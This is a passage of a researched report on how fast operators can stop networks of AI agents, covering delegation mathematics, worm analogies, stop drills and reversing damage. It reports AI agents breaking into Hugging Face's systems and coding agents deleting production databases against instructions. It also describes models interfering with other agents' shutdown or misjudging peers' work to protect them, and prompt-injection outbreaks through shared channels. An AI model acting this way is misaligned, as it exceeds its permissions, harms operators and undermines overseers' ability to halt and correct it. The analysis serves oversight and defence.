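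OpenAI's new rules mostly address noticing and deciding. The company wants its monitoring system, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts then fall under the 30-minute rule described earlier. Together, the two steps should take at most an hour, in which the agents would have made about 320 recorded actions at the pace of their busiest day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had decided differently than they did on 27 June.

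Safety filters also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The company first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and says it then finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. A company can shorten this part of the delay by choosing and testing such a model before it needs one.

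### A 90-minute deadline

A government order in June 2026 is rare evidence of how quickly a company can act once someone else has made the decision. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

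Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, which cut off every agent that depended on them. A stop that spared American users would have taken longer to arrange.

Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, and may have needed less. The government issued the order three days after Fable 5's public release, because of a method for bypassing the model's safeguards. If officials spent just one of those days deciding whether to issue the order, the decision took 16 times as long as the company had to comply.

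Whether 90 minutes is fast depends on how quickly the agents act. In that time, they could take about 245 actions at the average pace recorded in the Hugging Face attack, or 5.4 million at 1,000 actions a second.

### How often anybody stops an AI system

Because one incident and one government order cannot show what usually happens, Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near harm involving AI. It held 1,480 incidents as of May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and decided the cases involving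 agents or physical harm himself.

He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. He did not count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, when a shopping-mall security robot ran into a small child in 2016, it went back to its patrol, and the mall withdrew its robots only days later. In the other 241 incidents, a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in 32, and companies, agencies and courts stopped it in 209.

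Perez also asked what had been missing when nothing stopped the system. He found no case in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. The last column covers only agentic systems, and its first figure is his total minus the other two.

| What was missing | All 972 incidents without a stop | The 82 involving agentic systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: somebody could have stopped the system but did not | 340 (35%) | 47 (57%) |
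| Legal or institutional authority to stop it | 506 (52%) | 5 (6%) |
| The technology to stop it | 126 (13%) | 30 (37%) |

Across all systems, this supports the view that people and institutions are the main obstacle. For agentic systems, Perez concludes that the missing element was usually technical in the 35 of 82 incidents where something was missing. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it, so technology was the obstacle in fewer than half of the incidents, which is consistent with that view. A stop can go unused because someone was slow to notice the problem, as when a driver brakes too late, or because they were indecisive.

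We can learn little about software agents from these figures, because Perez's agentic systems include driverless cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 incidents with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5. Much of the 506 comes from his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as lacking a legal remedy, though a reader could argue that the technology to screen out such content is missing too. The true share of AI failures that nobody stops is probably below 80%, because the database collects reports of things that went wrong, and an operator who stops an agent in time seldom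 has anything to report.

Perez asks whether a stop happened and what prevented it, but doesn't measure how long it took. His data show that people often fail to stop harmful systems at all, which is related to the claim about delay but doesn't prove it.

### What the law requires about speed

Lawmakers could push companies to notice and decide faster by setting deadlines, but they have mostly concentrated on the stop mechanism. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state", but it sets no time limit. Reaching a safe state can also take longer than cutting the power, so a company could comply with a slow procedure.

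The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, is only a bill, so it creates no binding deadline. Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems by early October, when Perez completed his study. An executive order issued in June 2026 recognises the risks of agents but does not specify who may order a halt, and Perez finds the same gap in the EU's law.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. A similar limit would be too long for agents. Within 48 hours of their first success against Hugging Face's systems, the agents had taken administrator control of some of those systems and copied private code. OpenAI's internal 30-minute rule is much stricter than any of these laws, but OpenAI set it and can change it.

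### Incidents that leave no time

People who worry about speed can reply that the incidents found so far may be the slow ones. The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days and left thousands of traces that monitoring tools could connect. An agent that copied one file and stopped would leave far fewer, and the theft might never appear in an incident database. The measured rates also describe the agents of 2025 and 2026, and they could rise as operators run more agents and faster models shorten the wait between actions.

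The agents at Hugging Face were thousands of times slower than Knight's router, but they still needed only hours to do serious damage. According to noze, they ran their first command on the company's machines at 16:07 on 11 July and had administrator access to several groups of its computers by 22:43. An alarm that reached somebody within an hour might have prevented that, but one that nobody saw until Monday could not have.

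A single action can also do all the damage. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his company's live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that the deletion took seconds. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but the time is plausible because deleting a database takes only one command. Neither faster noticing nor a faster kill switch would have saved the data. Only a limit set in advance, such as requiring a person to approve deletions, could have prevented the loss.

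Each of the four parts' share of the delay will also change as companies improve their alarms. Suppose a monitoring program detects trouble and decides to stop it within one minute, and the order takes another three minutes to reach every agent, as in Pan's example. Sending would then account for three quarters of the delay, and the speed of the kill switch would matter again.

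## Whether a stop order can reach agents faster than they delegate

Agents can start new agents while a stop order is on its way. Whether the order reaches them all depends on whether the operator can send it to every agent at once or has to send it to the first agent and rely on each agent to pass it to the ones it started. Delegation is a large part of the disagreement between people who rely on kill switches and circuit breakers, who expect a stop order to reach every agent, and people who want limits set in advance, who expect it to miss some.

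### One order to every agent

Suppose each agent starts new agents at an average rate λ, and a broadcast order stops them all after a time *T*. Meanwhile the number of agents grows, on average, by a factor of

*e*^(λ*T*)

The table shows how many agents are running when the order takes effect, if there were 1,000 at the start.

| Each agent starts a new one every | Order takes 1 minute | Order takes 3 minutes | Order takes 10 minutes |
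| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 1,100 | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| 2 minutes | 1,650 | 4,500 | 148,000 |
| 1 minute | 2,700 | 20,000 | 22 million |

The three-minute column matches the slowest case of Pan's kill switch. A three-minute delay does little harm if agents delegate every ten minutes, but if they delegate every minute, their number grows 20-fold before the delay ends.

If the network begins at *r* actions per unit of time, the overshoot is no longer *rT* but

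*r*(*e*^(λ*T*) − 1) / λ

Speeding up the stop order therefore reduces the overshoot much more in a growing network than in one of fixed size, where halving the delay halves the overshoot. If each agent continuously starts others at an average rate of one per minute, cutting the delay from ten minutes to five reduces the overshoot about 150-fold.

A broadcast ends the activity at time *T* however fast the agents delegate, provided it also reaches agents that started after the operator sent it. A message sent once to a list of agents misses these later agents, but a setting that every agent has to check before starting work reaches them.

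Blocking new launches first helps even more. Suppose the operator can do that within ten seconds, while halting the existing agents still takes three minutes. If each agent launches one new agent a minute, the 1,000 agents grow to about 1,180 instead of 20,000. OpenAI also blocked new launches when it stopped its tests in July 2026.

### An order passed from parent to child

An operator cannot send a stop order directly to agents it doesn't know about. If its agent hands a task to another company's agent, which starts several more, that second agent may have the only record of them. The order then has to follow the same path as the delegation.

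A piece of mathematics from 1990 describes this race. Aldous and Krebs (1990), in *The 'birth-and-assassination' process*, studied a population in which nothing can kill a child until its parent has died. They were interested in queues, but the process works like this for agents:

- Each agent starts new agents at random moments, at an average rate λ, until the order stops it.
- The order takes a random time to stop the first agent, with an average of 1/μ.
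- Only then does the order set off towards the agents that the first one started. It takes a separate random time to stop each of them, again with an average of 1/μ.
- Their children have to wait in turn, and go on delegating while they wait.

The random times are exponentially distributed, so an order that has been travelling for a minute is no more likely to arrive in the next second than one just sent.

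The order is certain to stop every agent eventually if it moves at least four times as fast as the agents delegate, that is, if λ ≤ μ/4. Bordenave (2008), in *On the birth-and-assassination process*, proved this for the case where λ is exactly μ/4. If λ is more than μ/4, some agents may keep ahead of the order forever.

The order must be more than slightly faster than delegation, because it cannot start toward a child until it has reached the parent. The first agent's children therefore last twice as long on average as it does, and later generations last longer still. A slightly faster order would be enough if it started toward each agent when that agent started. An agent would then last 1/μ on average and start λ/μ others, and a population dies out if its members have fewer than one successor each on average.

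The quarter comes from adding up these head starts. On average, the first agent starts λ/μ children, and the next four generations have 2(λ/μ)², 5(λ/μ)³, 14(λ/μ)⁴ and 42(λ/μ)⁵ members. The multipliers 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 are Catalan numbers, a sequence in which the ratio of each term to the one before rises towards 4 without reaching it. The average size of each generation is the previous average multiplied by this ratio and by λ/μ. Generations therefore shrink on average if λ/μ is a quarter or less, and eventually grow if it is larger.

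As an example, let the order take one minute on average to pass from an agent to each of its children.

| Average number of agents | Each agent starts a new one every 5 minutes (λ = 0.2) | Each agent starts a new one every 2 minutes (λ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children of the first agent | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2nd generation | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 3rd generation | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 5th generation | 0.01 | 1.3 |
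| 10th generation | 0.002 | 16 |
| 20th generation | 0.00007 | 6,260 |

In the first case, the order reaches every agent, and the average total is about 1.4 agents, including the first. In the second, the order moves twice as fast as the agents delegate but can still fail to reach them all. In two runs out of three, it stops the first agent before that agent has started any others. The large averages come from the runs in which the order arrives too late.

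Aldous and Krebs also covered delays that aren't exponential. The order eventually reaches every agent if some positive number *u* makes λφ(*u*)/*u* less than 1, where φ(*u*) is the average of *e*^(*uK*) and *K* is the time one handover takes. For exponential delays averaging one minute, φ(*u*) is 1/(1 − *u*), and the expression has a minimum of 4λ at *u* = ½, so the limit is again a quarter of a new agent a minute. If every handover takes exactly one minute, φ(*u*) is *e*^*u*, the minimum is *e*λ, and the limit rises to about 0.37 new agents a minute. A predictable relay can therefore keep up with faster delegation than an erratic one with the same average delay.

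Even below the limit, a low average total does not rule out very large totals. Bordenave's formula for the tail implies that when λ is 0.2, a total ten times as large is about 400 times as rare. When λ is 0.24, just under the limit, it is only about 30 times as rare, although the average total is still below two agents. An operator could see many small overruns and then a very large one even though nothing had changed.

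A delayed stop order also has more agents to reach. Suppose people take 20 minutes to notice the trouble and stop the first agent, and each agent starts another every five minutes. A broadcast that took effect at that moment would stop about 55 agents. An order that began passing from parent to child at that moment would have to stop about 250, because the agents it had not yet reached would keep starting others.

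### Limited numbers and uneven delegation

The model allows for unlimited agents, unlike real networks. Bordenave studied a finite population by applying the model to a rumour. Everyone who believes the rumour passes it on at random. A person who learns that it is false stops spreading it and starts correcting the people they told. If the rumour spreads at no more than a quarter of the speed of the corrections, the number of people who hear it stays small however large the population is. If it spreads faster, it may reach a fixed share of the population. The corrections still eventually reach everyone who believes the rumour, because it runs out of new listeners and nobody who knows the truth goes back to believing it.

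An agent network is also limited by its operator's servers and money. Above the quarter, the agents may fill the available capacity before the order overtakes them. A cap on how many agents can run at once does not fully solve this, because each agent the order stops frees a place that an active agent can fill with a new one. A cap on total launches avoids the problem.

Agents also differ in how much they delegate. In a common arrangement, one coordinating agent starts workers that cannot start other agents, so delegation ends after one generation, whatever the rates are. If the workers may start one more layer, the second case in the table comes to two agents on average (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) instead of growing without limit. A network becomes hard to stop when agents can start agents like themselves, which an operator can forbid.

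A related result concerns errors that spread through teams of agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled a team as a network in which each agent reads what some of the others write. An error begins to spread when

βρ(*A*) > δ

where β is the chance in each round that an agent picks up the error from one agent it reads, δ is the chance that it drops the error, and ρ(*A*) is a measure of how densely the agents are connected. In a team of ten that all read each other, ρ(*A*) is 9. An error can then spread even if an agent is eight times as likely to drop it as to pick it up from any one source. Teams were especially sensitive to errors at hubs, the agents that many others read. Xie and colleagues studied errors, not agents starting other agents, but an order that has to travel through a team would probably do well to reach the hubs first.

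Cutting off a model or passwords that all the agents share affects them all at once, as a broadcast would, except for agents that can get a model or passwords elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report in which Anthropic raises the possibility that AI models could copy themselves without access to a data centre.

### What happened with internet worms

Computer worms offer real-world evidence of such a race, because a worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and each copy does the same. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, was the fastest worm recorded up to that time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, a one-minute delay multiplies the infections by more than 130. To catch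 up with the worm, an order that had to pass from each infected machine to the ones it had infected would have needed to average three seconds or less per machine.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and separate from legitimate traffic. But Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so the blocking relieved crowded networks but did not limit the spread. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, which would have protected any machine that had it installed.

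If Slammer had kept up its first-minute pace, one copy would have become 75,000, roughly the number of infected machines the researchers counted, in under two and a half minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the copies began to compete for bandwidth after about three minutes, and growth slowed. This gave defenders several more minutes, but they needed an hour.

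Slammer was a tiny program that fitted in a single message, while an AI agent has to wait for a large model. Even so, if every agent started another at each ten-second step, the number of agents would double every ten seconds, nearly as fast as Slammer spread. Useful agents spend most of their steps on other things. If one step in 20 starts a new agent, each agent starts one every 200 seconds, and an order passed from parent to child has to average 50 seconds or less per handover. Pan's three-minute kill switch would be too slow for that, but it would be tolerable if the order were broadcast to all agents at once.

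In *Internet Quarantine*, also published in 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out how fast a defence has to be. They based their simulated worm on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines over fourteen hours in 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. They compared two defences and counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections at or below 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95 runs out of 100.

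One defence blocked infected machines individually by address, and had to block each within 20 minutes of its infection. An infected machine in the simulation took about that long to find a new victim, so the result agrees with the rule that each copy must have fewer than one successor. If the blocks had instead passed from each machine to the ones it had infected, with exponentially distributed delays, the quarter rule would have required an average delay of five minutes or less.

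The other defence used a filter that recognised the worm itself, so one alert blocked every copy, as a broadcast does. This defence had two hours to respond. Against a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, it had only two minutes, even with the filter on every machine.

Coverage mattered as much as speed. *Internet Quarantine* simulated filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers, covering 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected 18% of vulnerable machines, and reacting in under a second did not help, because the worm used the few routes that remained open. Placement also mattered. With a two-hour reaction time and the slower worm, filters at the edges of three quarters of customer networks left more than a quarter of machines infected, while filters at the 40 largest providers kept the figure below 5%. Most traffic passes through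 a few large providers, much as many agents' decisions pass through a few companies' models.

By the same arithmetic, stopping nearly every agent is less reassuring than it sounds. If a broadcast misses 0.3% of a network, the remaining agents need fewer than nine doublings to replace all those it stopped. If each agent starts another every ten minutes on average, that would take about an hour.

Agents can also spread a problem to agents they did not start. Wang and Saxena warn that one compromised agent could set off an outbreak by writing malicious instructions into a channel that ten other agents read. If each reader has more than a one-in-ten chance of obeying and writing to a similar channel, each compromised agent will compromise more than one other on average. A stop order that follows the record of who started whom would miss such an outbreak, because the instructions spread through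 shared channels instead.

### Work that outlasts the agent

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its work. On Linux and similar operating systems, the programs that a program has started can keep running after it ends, and the system assigns them a new parent. Stopping the parent first can therefore be a mistake, since it may hold the only record of what it started. In the birth-and-assassination process, the order always passes from a stopped parent to its children, but a crashed program doesn't pass it on. The operator needs a separate record of each launch, kept where the agents cannot alter it.

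Queued work is easier to overlook because it hasn't started yet. The agent that was looking for cheaper suppliers, for example, might have given 200 emails to a mail program that sends a few every minute, and scheduled a round of reminders for Monday. Even if the operator halted that agent and every agent it had started, the emails would keep going out.

Some queues reassign tasks that a halt has interrupted. If a program takes a task from the queue and doesn't report back in time, the queue gives the task to another program. This is a sensible way to handle crashes, but killing a program halfway through a payment may cause a second program to attempt the same payment. The operator should therefore freeze the queues before halting the programs that serve them, and cancel any scheduled tasks.

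Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, gives a hypothetical example from a military supply system. An operator finds bad data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows a confirmation, which is accurate for the part of the system that sent it, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. By the time anyone could find out, it is too late to cancel them safely.

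### Confirming that everything has stopped

An operator who sends an order over an unreliable channel cannot be sure of getting proof that every agent has stopped. Computer scientists explain this with a story about two generals camped on either side of an enemy town. Either would lose if he attacked alone, so neither will attack unless he is certain the other will. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn and waits for a reply. The second replies, but cannot rely on the plan until he knows his reply arrived, and that confirmation needs a confirmation too.

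No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some plan did work, and choose the one that uses the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he has to attack either way. The other general must then also attack whether or not he receives it, or the first might attack alone. The plan would therefore still work without the last message, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest messages.

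The operator of an agent network has an easier task than the generals, because an agent can stop without knowing whether the operator has learned that it stopped. The operator needs only one truthful acknowledgement to know that an agent has stopped, though that acknowledgement is not guaranteed to arrive. The generals' problem applies in full to a ceasefire in which each army will stop only if it is certain that the other will.

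If an agent doesn't acknowledge a stop order, the operator can't tell whether it has stopped. Suppose an operator sends the order three times to each of 10,000 agents, every agent acknowledges each copy it receives, and the network loses one message in ten at random. About 10 agents never receive the order and keep working, but the operator hears nothing from about 69. The other 59 received the order and stopped, but their acknowledgements were lost.

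Sending the order again shrinks both groups, as long as each copy is lost independently of the others. If a broken connection has cut off some agents, every copy sent to them fails, and the operator has to wait for the repair or for the agents' permissions to expire.

When agents pass a stop order down to the agents they started, acknowledgements can travel back up. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method like this in 1980 for detecting when a computation spread over many machines had finished. To confirm a stop this way, each agent counts the agents it started that haven't yet reported back. It reports to its own parent only after it has stopped work and its count has reached zero. When the agent at the top reports, every agent below it has stopped too. If one agent at the bottom doesn't report, none of the agents above it does either, so the operator knows that the stop is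 incomplete but not where it failed.

Asking the agents one by one whether they are idle is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Suppose the operator asks agent D, which is idle. Agent E then hands D a task and finishes its own work. When the operator asks E, it is also idle. Both answers were true when given, but D is now working. The operator can prevent this by making agents refuse new tasks once they receive the stop order, or by counting every task handed over as unfinished until somebody accounts for it.

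All of this assumes that an agent's acknowledgement is true. Eurasia Review calls for independent records that confirm a halt, and these are often available. For example, a bank's log shows whether payments have stopped, whatever the agents report.

### Agents that do not pass the order on

A stop order that travels through agents depends on every one of them to relay it. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing to do so, about 5% of the agents five handovers down never receive the order, or roughly 500 out of 10,000. The quarter rule doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees a complete stop only if every handover eventually succeeds. One failure leaves a whole branch running, however slowly the agents delegate.

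Agents can fail in this way because they crash or misread a message, but some may do so because they interfere with another agent's shutdown, as a September 2026 study of 17 AI models found agents sometimes did. When one agent supervises another, the trouble may begin before anyone gives an order. SOFX's *AI Models Secretly Schemed to Prevent Each Other From Being Shut Down* quotes a Fortune report on research suggesting that managing agents may misjudge an agent's work if a bad review could get it shut down. An operator who relies on such reviews would notice problems late.

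Both risks are good reasons to keep agents out of the chain of command. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. A stop order sent to the harness removes the agent's tools, provided the agent cannot edit the harness to get them back.

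### Stop drills

The rates in these examples are invented. Whether an order can overtake a particular network depends on its real rates, which an organisation could measure by stopping its agents on purpose. In late 2026, Homeland Security Newswire proposed "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It recommends running the drills on agents working as a team, and giving agents no access until they pass. Eurasia Review asks defence programmes to prove, under stress, that they can withdraw authority from every delegated process within the time the mission allows, so a drill would have to test timing as well as obedience.

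Eurasia Review reports that on 28 July 2026 the British AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its tests, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That may be fast enough for a fixed number of agents. But if each agent had been starting another every ten minutes on average, the number of agents would have grown about 400-fold in that hour.

A useful drill would run a team of agents of normal size on harmless copies of its normal tasks, including delegation, and send the stop order without warning. It should measure the time from the order to the last action recorded by outside services, not to the first confirmation on the operator's screen. Staff would then search for orphaned tasks and queued work. They could repeat the drill with a larger team, with more layers of delegation, with part of the network disconnected, and with one agent set to ignore the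 order.

If the time from the stop order to the last agent's action stays about the same as the team grows, the order is working as a broadcast, and the people who trust automatic halts are right about that network. If the time lengthens with each added layer, the order is passing from parent to child, and the operator has to compare the handover time with the delegation rate. If the agents delegate faster than a quarter of the order's speed, only a limit set in advance will reliably contain them.

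One successful drill would be weak evidence that a stop order works, and even 30 in a row are consistent with an order that fails almost one time in ten. Close to the quarter, most drills would end quickly but a rare one would run far longer, so the slowest result is more informative than the average.

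## What can be undone after a late stop

How much a late stop matters depends on what the agents were doing and whether it can be reversed. If an operator could reverse everything its agents did during the stop delay, it would lose only the time and money spent on repairs. People who fear late stops are mostly thinking of weapons, and an explosion can't be reversed, while people who trust automatic halts often point to stock markets, where exchanges have cancelled thousands of trades after the event.

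### Degrees of reversibility

Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. tianpan.co's *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), from the same site as Pan's essay on kill switches, ranks agents' actions on four levels. The easiest to undo are those the operator fully controls, such as saving a draft. Next come actions that somebody can reverse, but only with some loss, such as charging a customer.

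How much can be undone also depends on how late the stop comes. Suppose agents make one payment a second, and the bank will cancel any payment up to 30 minutes after it is made. If the operator stops the agents after 20 minutes and cancels at once, it recovers all 1,200 payments. After an hour it recovers 1,800 out of 3,600, and after a day only 1,800 out of 86,400, or about 2%. The irreversible share *q* therefore rises with the stop delay *T*, although they are separate factors in the formula *qrT*. Noticing a problem late is worse than it looks because it also uses up the time in which repairs are possible.

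An action is also harder to reverse once other people have acted on it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock from a supplier and add the customer to a mailing list, and refunding the money reverses neither.

One option is to also reverse everything that depended on the sale, but these reversals can spread through a database without limit. Korth and his co-authors preferred to leave the later work in place. The shop's records would then be consistent, though they might differ from what they would have been if the sale had never happened.

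### Cancelled trades

Exchanges undid part of the 2010 flash crash the same day. After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed that they would all cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, described this rule to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*.

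Cancelling trades from the plunge of May 6, 2010 was fairly easy because American share trades then took three business days to settle, so the money and shares had not yet changed hands. The exchanges also had a good idea of what the prices should have been. According to InvestmentNews' *Biggest loser in May 6 plunge?*, about 160 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of investments and trade like single shares, temporarily lost almost all their value. The shares in those baskets had mostly fallen much less.

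But the cut-off left losers on both sides. If a share cost $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled sales at $16 or less. An investor who sold at $15 got the share back, but one who sold at $17 did not, and lost $23 compared with the earlier price. The exchanges cancelled about 20,000 trades, and FOW notes that many more at badly depressed prices stood. Some of the sellers in those trades had probably left standing orders with no minimum price.

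Buyers could lose too. Suppose a firm bought the share at $15 and resold it at $30 a few minutes later. The exchange cancelled the purchase but not the sale, because $30 is only 25% below $40. The firm thought it had made $15, but it had sold a share it didn't own. If it had to pay $40 for a replacement, it lost $10. A firm that expects this has a good reason not to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

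The exchanges chose the 60% line only after the event, and Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes confusion in the next few days about which trades they would cancel. They then adopted fixed rules. Instinet (2011) describes one under which the exchanges cancelled trades more than 10% from a reference price if an event affected between 5 and 20 stocks. For the $40 share, that would move the line from $16 to $36. This would protect the investor who sold at $17 but also take shares back from many more buyers.

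Fixed rules were in place when Knight Capital's router failed in August 2012. In a statement published in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said the rules had given the market certainty about which trades the exchanges could cancel. According to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*, early reports said the exchanges would cancel a large percentage of Knight's trades, but most of them stood, which was expensive for Knight. Under the rules, cancellation depended on how far a price had moved, regardless of whether somebody had made a mistake. The SEC found only 37 stocks out of 154 in which the price moved more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

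Knight therefore had to close its unwanted positions at its own expense, losing about seven cents on each dollar. By that measure Knight's trades were reversible, but the cost of reversing them nearly destroyed the firm. Its trading had also given some investors better prices and others worse ones, and Knight's losses did not undo that.

### A counter-step for every step

Computer scientists had worked out a more orderly way to reverse unfinished work in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were interested in database jobs that run for hours or days. A database can treat such a job as a single unit, which either finishes or leaves no trace, but everyone else then has to wait for the data it is using. They proposed splitting the job into short steps and giving each one a compensating transaction, a planned counter-step that reverses its effect. They called a job of this kind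 a saga. If it has five steps and fails after the third, the system carries out

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

where each *C* is the counter-step for the *T* with the same number.

A counter-step should undo only the saga's own change, whereas restoring an old copy of the data also erases changes others have made since. Suppose 50 people have booked a flight. A saga books one more seat, making 51, and then two other customers book, making 53. If the saga then fails, the right counter-step subtracts one, which leaves 52. Putting the number back to 50 would erase the other two bookings.

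Even a correct counter-step may come too late to help everyone affected. If the saga had booked the last seat, the airline might have turned a customer away, and cancelling the booking would not bring that customer back. Garcia-Molina and Salem state that the system does not notify anyone who saw a result before it was reversed.

When parts of a saga run at the same time, the system kills all of them before it reverses anything. This order matters for agents because an agent that is still running could repeat the work the operator is trying to undo. If one process started another, the system reverses the second process's work first, then whatever the first had done before starting it. A record of which agent started which is useful here too.

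Engineers now use sagas to coordinate separate services that don't share a database, as The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* explains. An online order is a typical case. In the invented example below, an agent handles the order in five steps, and the operator halts the agent after the fourth.

| Step | Counter-step | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reserve the item | Release it | Another customer may have gone elsewhere |
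| 2. Charge the customer $80 | Refund $80 | A $2 card fee |
| 3. Book a courier | Cancel the booking | A $5 cancellation fee |
| 4. Email a confirmation to the customer | None | The customer expects a delivery |
| 5. Hand over the parcel | Not needed, because the agent never got this far | Nothing |

The operator works backwards by cancelling the courier, refunding the money and releasing the item, but can't make the customer forget the email. When a letter has already been sent, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second one that explains the problem. That helps, but the customer may have turned down another seller by then. The shop could avoid this by sending the email last, so that any halt partway through would come before it.

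Reversing the other steps costs $7 an order. If a network placed 100 such orders a second and took 60 seconds to stop, the shop would have to cancel 6,000 orders, which would cost $42,000 plus the staff's time. A late stop can be expensive even when every payment is recoverable.

Finishing the job sometimes takes less work than reversing it. If the customer really ordered the item, a person can hand the parcel to the courier and no counter-step is needed. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. Forward recovery doesn't help if the agent made up the order.

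Counter-steps can also fail, for instance because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version of each one, or having a programmer fix the fault by hand, which they admit is not elegant. Agents often have a more basic problem because, according to tianpan.co, they carry out sagas for which nobody wrote counter-steps. An agent that fails midway then leaves the job half done, with no way to reverse it.

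The changes that agents have already completed remain until somebody corrects them, even if a halt ends the activity everywhere, which Perez warns it may not. In an example in Gulf News, a business halts an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Staff then have to find out whether the payment is still pending or has gone through. They can cancel a pending payment themselves, but once the money has arrived, they may need the recipient to return it, and a recipient who has spent it may be unable to.

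### A database deleted in nine seconds

How easily a company can recover deleted data depends mainly on where it keeps the backups. In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, lost both its live database and its backups when an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them in a single request to the startup's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

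According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent found a mismatch in some credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that the company had not realised would allow this. The volume held the recent backups as well as the live data. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own account.

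Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were gone and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less reliable source that gets the weekday wrong, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion online. It also predicted that a full reconstruction would take weeks. PocketOS could not undo the deletion with its own backups, so recovery depended on its provider.

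The outage lasted 12,000 times as long as the deletion. As with the Replit deletion in 2025, a faster stop order would not have helped.

With the same agent, the same nine-second action and the same delay in stopping it, the results could have been very different depending on where the copies of the data were. If the agent had been working on a test copy, PocketOS could have made another copy and carried on. If the company had kept a separate backup from midnight and the agent had deleted the database at 3 p.m., it would have lost at most 15 hours of changes. Staff could have restored the rest and asked the rental firms to re-enter that day's bookings. If no copy had survived, the company would have lost everything.

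### Leaks, malicious software and weapons

If someone else has a copy of the data, a deletion can be reversed but a leak can't. The owner can sometimes make leaked data useless, as Hugging Face did during the July 2026 attack by cancelling stolen keys. Cancelling a key prevents further use, but the intruder keeps any data already read with it. Some data, such as a patient's medical history, can't be made useless this way.

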